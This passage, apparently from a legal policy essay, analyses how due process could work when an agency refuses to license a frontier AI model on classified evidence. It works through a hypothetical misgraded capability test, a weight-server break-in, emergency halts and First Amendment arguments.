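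A useful summary of the intelligence report might say that a foreign intelligence service gained access last spring to a server where the company stored model weights. The company could search its access records for those months, and it might find that the server held only an obsolete model. The intelligence agency may object to disclosing even "last spring". But it has an unusual reason to share the information, because the company is the victim and cannot stop a break-in it doesn't know about. If officials suspect an employee of helping the intruder, they could tell only outside counsel and one named security officer.

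### Eighteen misgraded tasks

The secret test has 200 dangerous tasks, and a model may pass no more than 110. The company's model passes 124, 14 over the limit. The company's cleared expert reads the transcripts and shows that 18 of those passes were grading mistakes, where the grading program recorded a success when the model printed the expected file name, although the attack had failed. The corrected score is 124 − 18 = 106, four below the limit.

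This illustrates the risk-of-error factor in *Mathews*, since the existing procedure produces a refusal and one added safeguard, the expert, reverses it. A judge reading the file alone would probably have seen a score of 124 and an apparently sound grading sheet. The closest real example is the Pentagon's mistake about backdoor access to Claude, which Anthropic "could have readily dispelled", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

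*Mathews* concerns the risk of error across all cases rather than in one company's, and these figures can be used to estimate it. If 106 passes were real, the model really failed 94 tasks, and the grader marked 18 of those, about 19 percent, as passes. If the grader makes the same mistake at the same rate with other models, a model that can really do 89 tasks would score about 89 + (0.19 × 111), or 110, which is slightly over the limit before rounding. Any model with a true score from 89 to 110 would be at serious risk of a wrongful refusal.

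The agency should still be wary of the corrected score, because an expert working for the company has a strong incentive to recheck the 124 passes and little incentive to recheck the 76 failures. If five of those failures were really successes, the true score would be 111 and the staff would have been right. The two sides should therefore regrade all 200 tasks. The score could also vary by chance. If success on each task is partly luck, the standard deviation between repeated tests could be as much as seven tasks. A score of 106 therefore supports rerunning the test more than it supports concluding that the model is safe.

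The other two *Mathews* factors also favor giving the expert access. The company could lose an existing product, and such losses can be very large. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the government's ban would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The government has a strong interest in keeping the tasks secret, but one more cleared reader adds little risk.

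### From tentative decision to court review

The Center for American Progress has proposed that any power to restrict an AI model come with mandatory disclosures, judicial review and access to courts. When some of the evidence is secret, the agency could proceed as follows. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. **Tentative decision, day 1.** The staff write down which condition the company fails and which evidence supports each finding. Colleagues who haven't read the classified material first make a recommendation on the open evidence alone.
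2. **Notice, day 3.** The agency tells the company that it intends to refuse, as *Hesai* requires, lists the four items, and gives a separate reason for each part it withholds.
3. **Disclosure, by day 10.** The company gets the unclassified evidence and the summaries. Its outside lawyers get the rival's data, and its cleared lawyer and expert begin reading the test.
4. **Written reply, by day 40.** The company answers in an open filing. Its cleared lawyer and expert file a classified supplement on the 18 tasks.
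5. **Closed session if needed, by day 55.** The agency holds one only for a factual dispute that it can't settle on paper. Unlike China Telecom, the company can name a useful witness: the expert would question the person who wrote the grading program, while the company's uncleared staff stay outside.
6. **Decision, by day 75.** The public part gives the reasons and says whether the open evidence is enough by itself. A confidential annex covers the rest, with separate sections for trade secrets and classified material so that different people can read each.
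7. **Court review.** The company has 60 days to petition, as under the supply chain statute. The judges receive the full file, including the test transcripts and the original intelligence report.

In the invented case, the reply and the closed session lead the agency to drop the secret test as a ground for refusal, because the full regrade confirms the score of 106. The agency also accepts the explanation for the gap in the logs. The rival's safeguards are better, but the statute requires only that the company's own safeguards work. The only remaining ground for refusal is the classified report.

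If the agency had skipped steps 2 through 5, the company would probably defeat a harmless-error argument under *Hesai*. The company would have much more trouble under *Al Haramain*, because it could hardly show how it would have answered transcripts it had never seen. If the agency had heard the company later and rejected its objections, the government would also cite the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling.

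### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that only the classified report supports the refusal. Under *Jifry*, the D.C. Circuit would probably uphold the refusal if the judges found the report convincing, even if the company's lawyers had never read it. The government might also cite *Nabizada v. Blinken*, an August 2026 ruling that upheld sanctions after officials disclosed the unclassified file and gave the judge the classified record. But LAW.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026) notes that the unclassified file documented the main reason for the sanctions, involvement in oil sales that benefited a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In the hypothetical case, the unclassified file would not contain the main reason for the refusal.

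The agency could often do better by inspecting the servers itself and showing the company what it found than by refusing the license on the report alone. If the inspectors confirmed the break-in, the agency could renew the license on condition that the company move the weights to a more secure system. It should also say whether it fears a past theft or continuing access, because refusing the license would not recover weights that a foreign service had already copied.

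Now suppose the license lets the company release new versions without further approval, and it plans to release one tomorrow. The agency can't finish a 75-day procedure by then, so it would have to halt the release first and hear the company afterward. *Hesai* allows this only with a particularized showing of need, and a fixed release date and a bad test result are far more specific than the fears the Pentagon offered in that case. The argument for halting first is strongest if the company is about to publish the weights. The halt should cover only the new version, and the agency should give the company the unclassified evidence within a few days.

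If each new version needed approval anyway, there would be no emergency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected a similar claim of urgency about future Claude models, partly because the Pentagon controlled when it would deploy them.

Congress is considering several emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, set a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). With a penalty that large, an agency would find it harder to justify concealing its plans on the grounds that the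 company would ignore an order.

If the applicant is new, it may have no protected interest. The invented statute helps because an applicant whose model meets all the conditions can claim an entitlement, but a statute that left more discretion to the agency would not. *Ralls* is also a weaker precedent for a new applicant, because the company in that case already owned the wind farms. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what a developer may expect before, during and after licensing. Congress should give new applicants the same procedure by statute, because a grading program makes the same mistakes whether or not the applicant has held a license before. Delay would hurt new applicants more, since they have no old license to use in the meantime.

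A foreign developer can have due process rights, as Hesai did, but one with no American office, property or customers might have none. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon can often use its supply chain law without advance notice, sometimes because the target is a foreign actor without such rights.

Even a foreign developer with full rights would probably see less of the evidence than an American one. Few of its engineers could get clearances, so it would depend on American lawyers and experts. If the intelligence service that reached its servers belonged to its home government, a detailed summary might warn that service. The agency would then have a good reason to limit the summary, though not to withhold the unclassified evidence.

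### The argument that releasing a model is speech

The company could also argue that releasing a model is speech, which the First Amendment protects. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes two versions of this argument. One compares weights to software code. It draws on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and didn't get it. A federal district court held that his source code was speech, as Lawfare recounts. The other version treats a model's answers as speech, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends it mainly by citing people's right to receive information. Courts haven't settled the question. The first court to face it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and the case then settled, according to Lyons (2026),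 in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*

If the company won this argument, the license requirement would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Mark and Scher explain that such a licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that the government must justify each refusal. The deadlines in the invented procedure would then have to be binding. A refusal based only on the classified report would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to justify it with evidence the company couldn't answer. Unpublished standards would also be a problem. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that the public does not know which models the administration's current framework covers.

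Mark and Scher reply that courts probably won't protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas. They do expect courts to protect training algorithms and text that people produce with a model. They also argue that a rule needs fewer safeguards if it doesn't depend on the content of speech. That argument works better for a hacking test, which measures what a model can do, than for a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon. Even for the weapons test, they think the government could prevail, because the Supreme Court in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) let the government forbid conflict resolution training for designated terrorist groups. Their reply is fairly persuasive about weights but less so about a chatbot that mainly produces text. An agency would be wise to adopt the stricter safeguards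 anyway, since the hypothetical procedure already includes most of them.

### Delay, leaks and cost

Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, where seventy-five days is a long time. The model stays on sale during a renewal, so the public bears the risk of delay. The agency can reduce that risk by ordering a temporary halt if it has evidence of immediate danger.

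Security clearances could cause a much longer delay. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so a company that started looking for a cleared expert on day 3 would almost certainly be too late. Companies should nominate a lawyer and an expert when they first apply for a license, and the agency should keep a pool of cleared experts for those that can't find one. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would delay most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Congress kept that delay, the agency could at least use it to get people cleared.

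Leaks are a serious objection because nobody can fully undo one. Mark and Scher cite Jack Teixeira, a guardsman who pleaded guilty to sharing Top Secret defense information. His case shows that anyone with access could leak, including the government's own staff. They also note that officials sometimes avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets, so the threat of prison isn't a complete safeguard. The agency should limit the number of readers and keep the documents in its reading room. It can let more people see the test than the intelligence report, because evaluators can write new hacking tasks if the old ones leak, though at considerable expense, but they can't replace an informant whom a leak has exposed.

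The procedure would also cost money, though not much by the standards of frontier AI. At an hour per transcript, one expert would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to regrade the whole test. Two experts could finish between disclosure and the deadline for the reply. An AI agency could not easily argue, as the Treasury did in *Al Haramain*, that such measures would overwhelm it, since few companies build frontier models. The expense would matter more to a start-up, which might pay nearly as much as a large company to challenge one test. The agency could charge larger developers higher license fees and use the money to hire a neutral expert when a small applicant can't afford its own.
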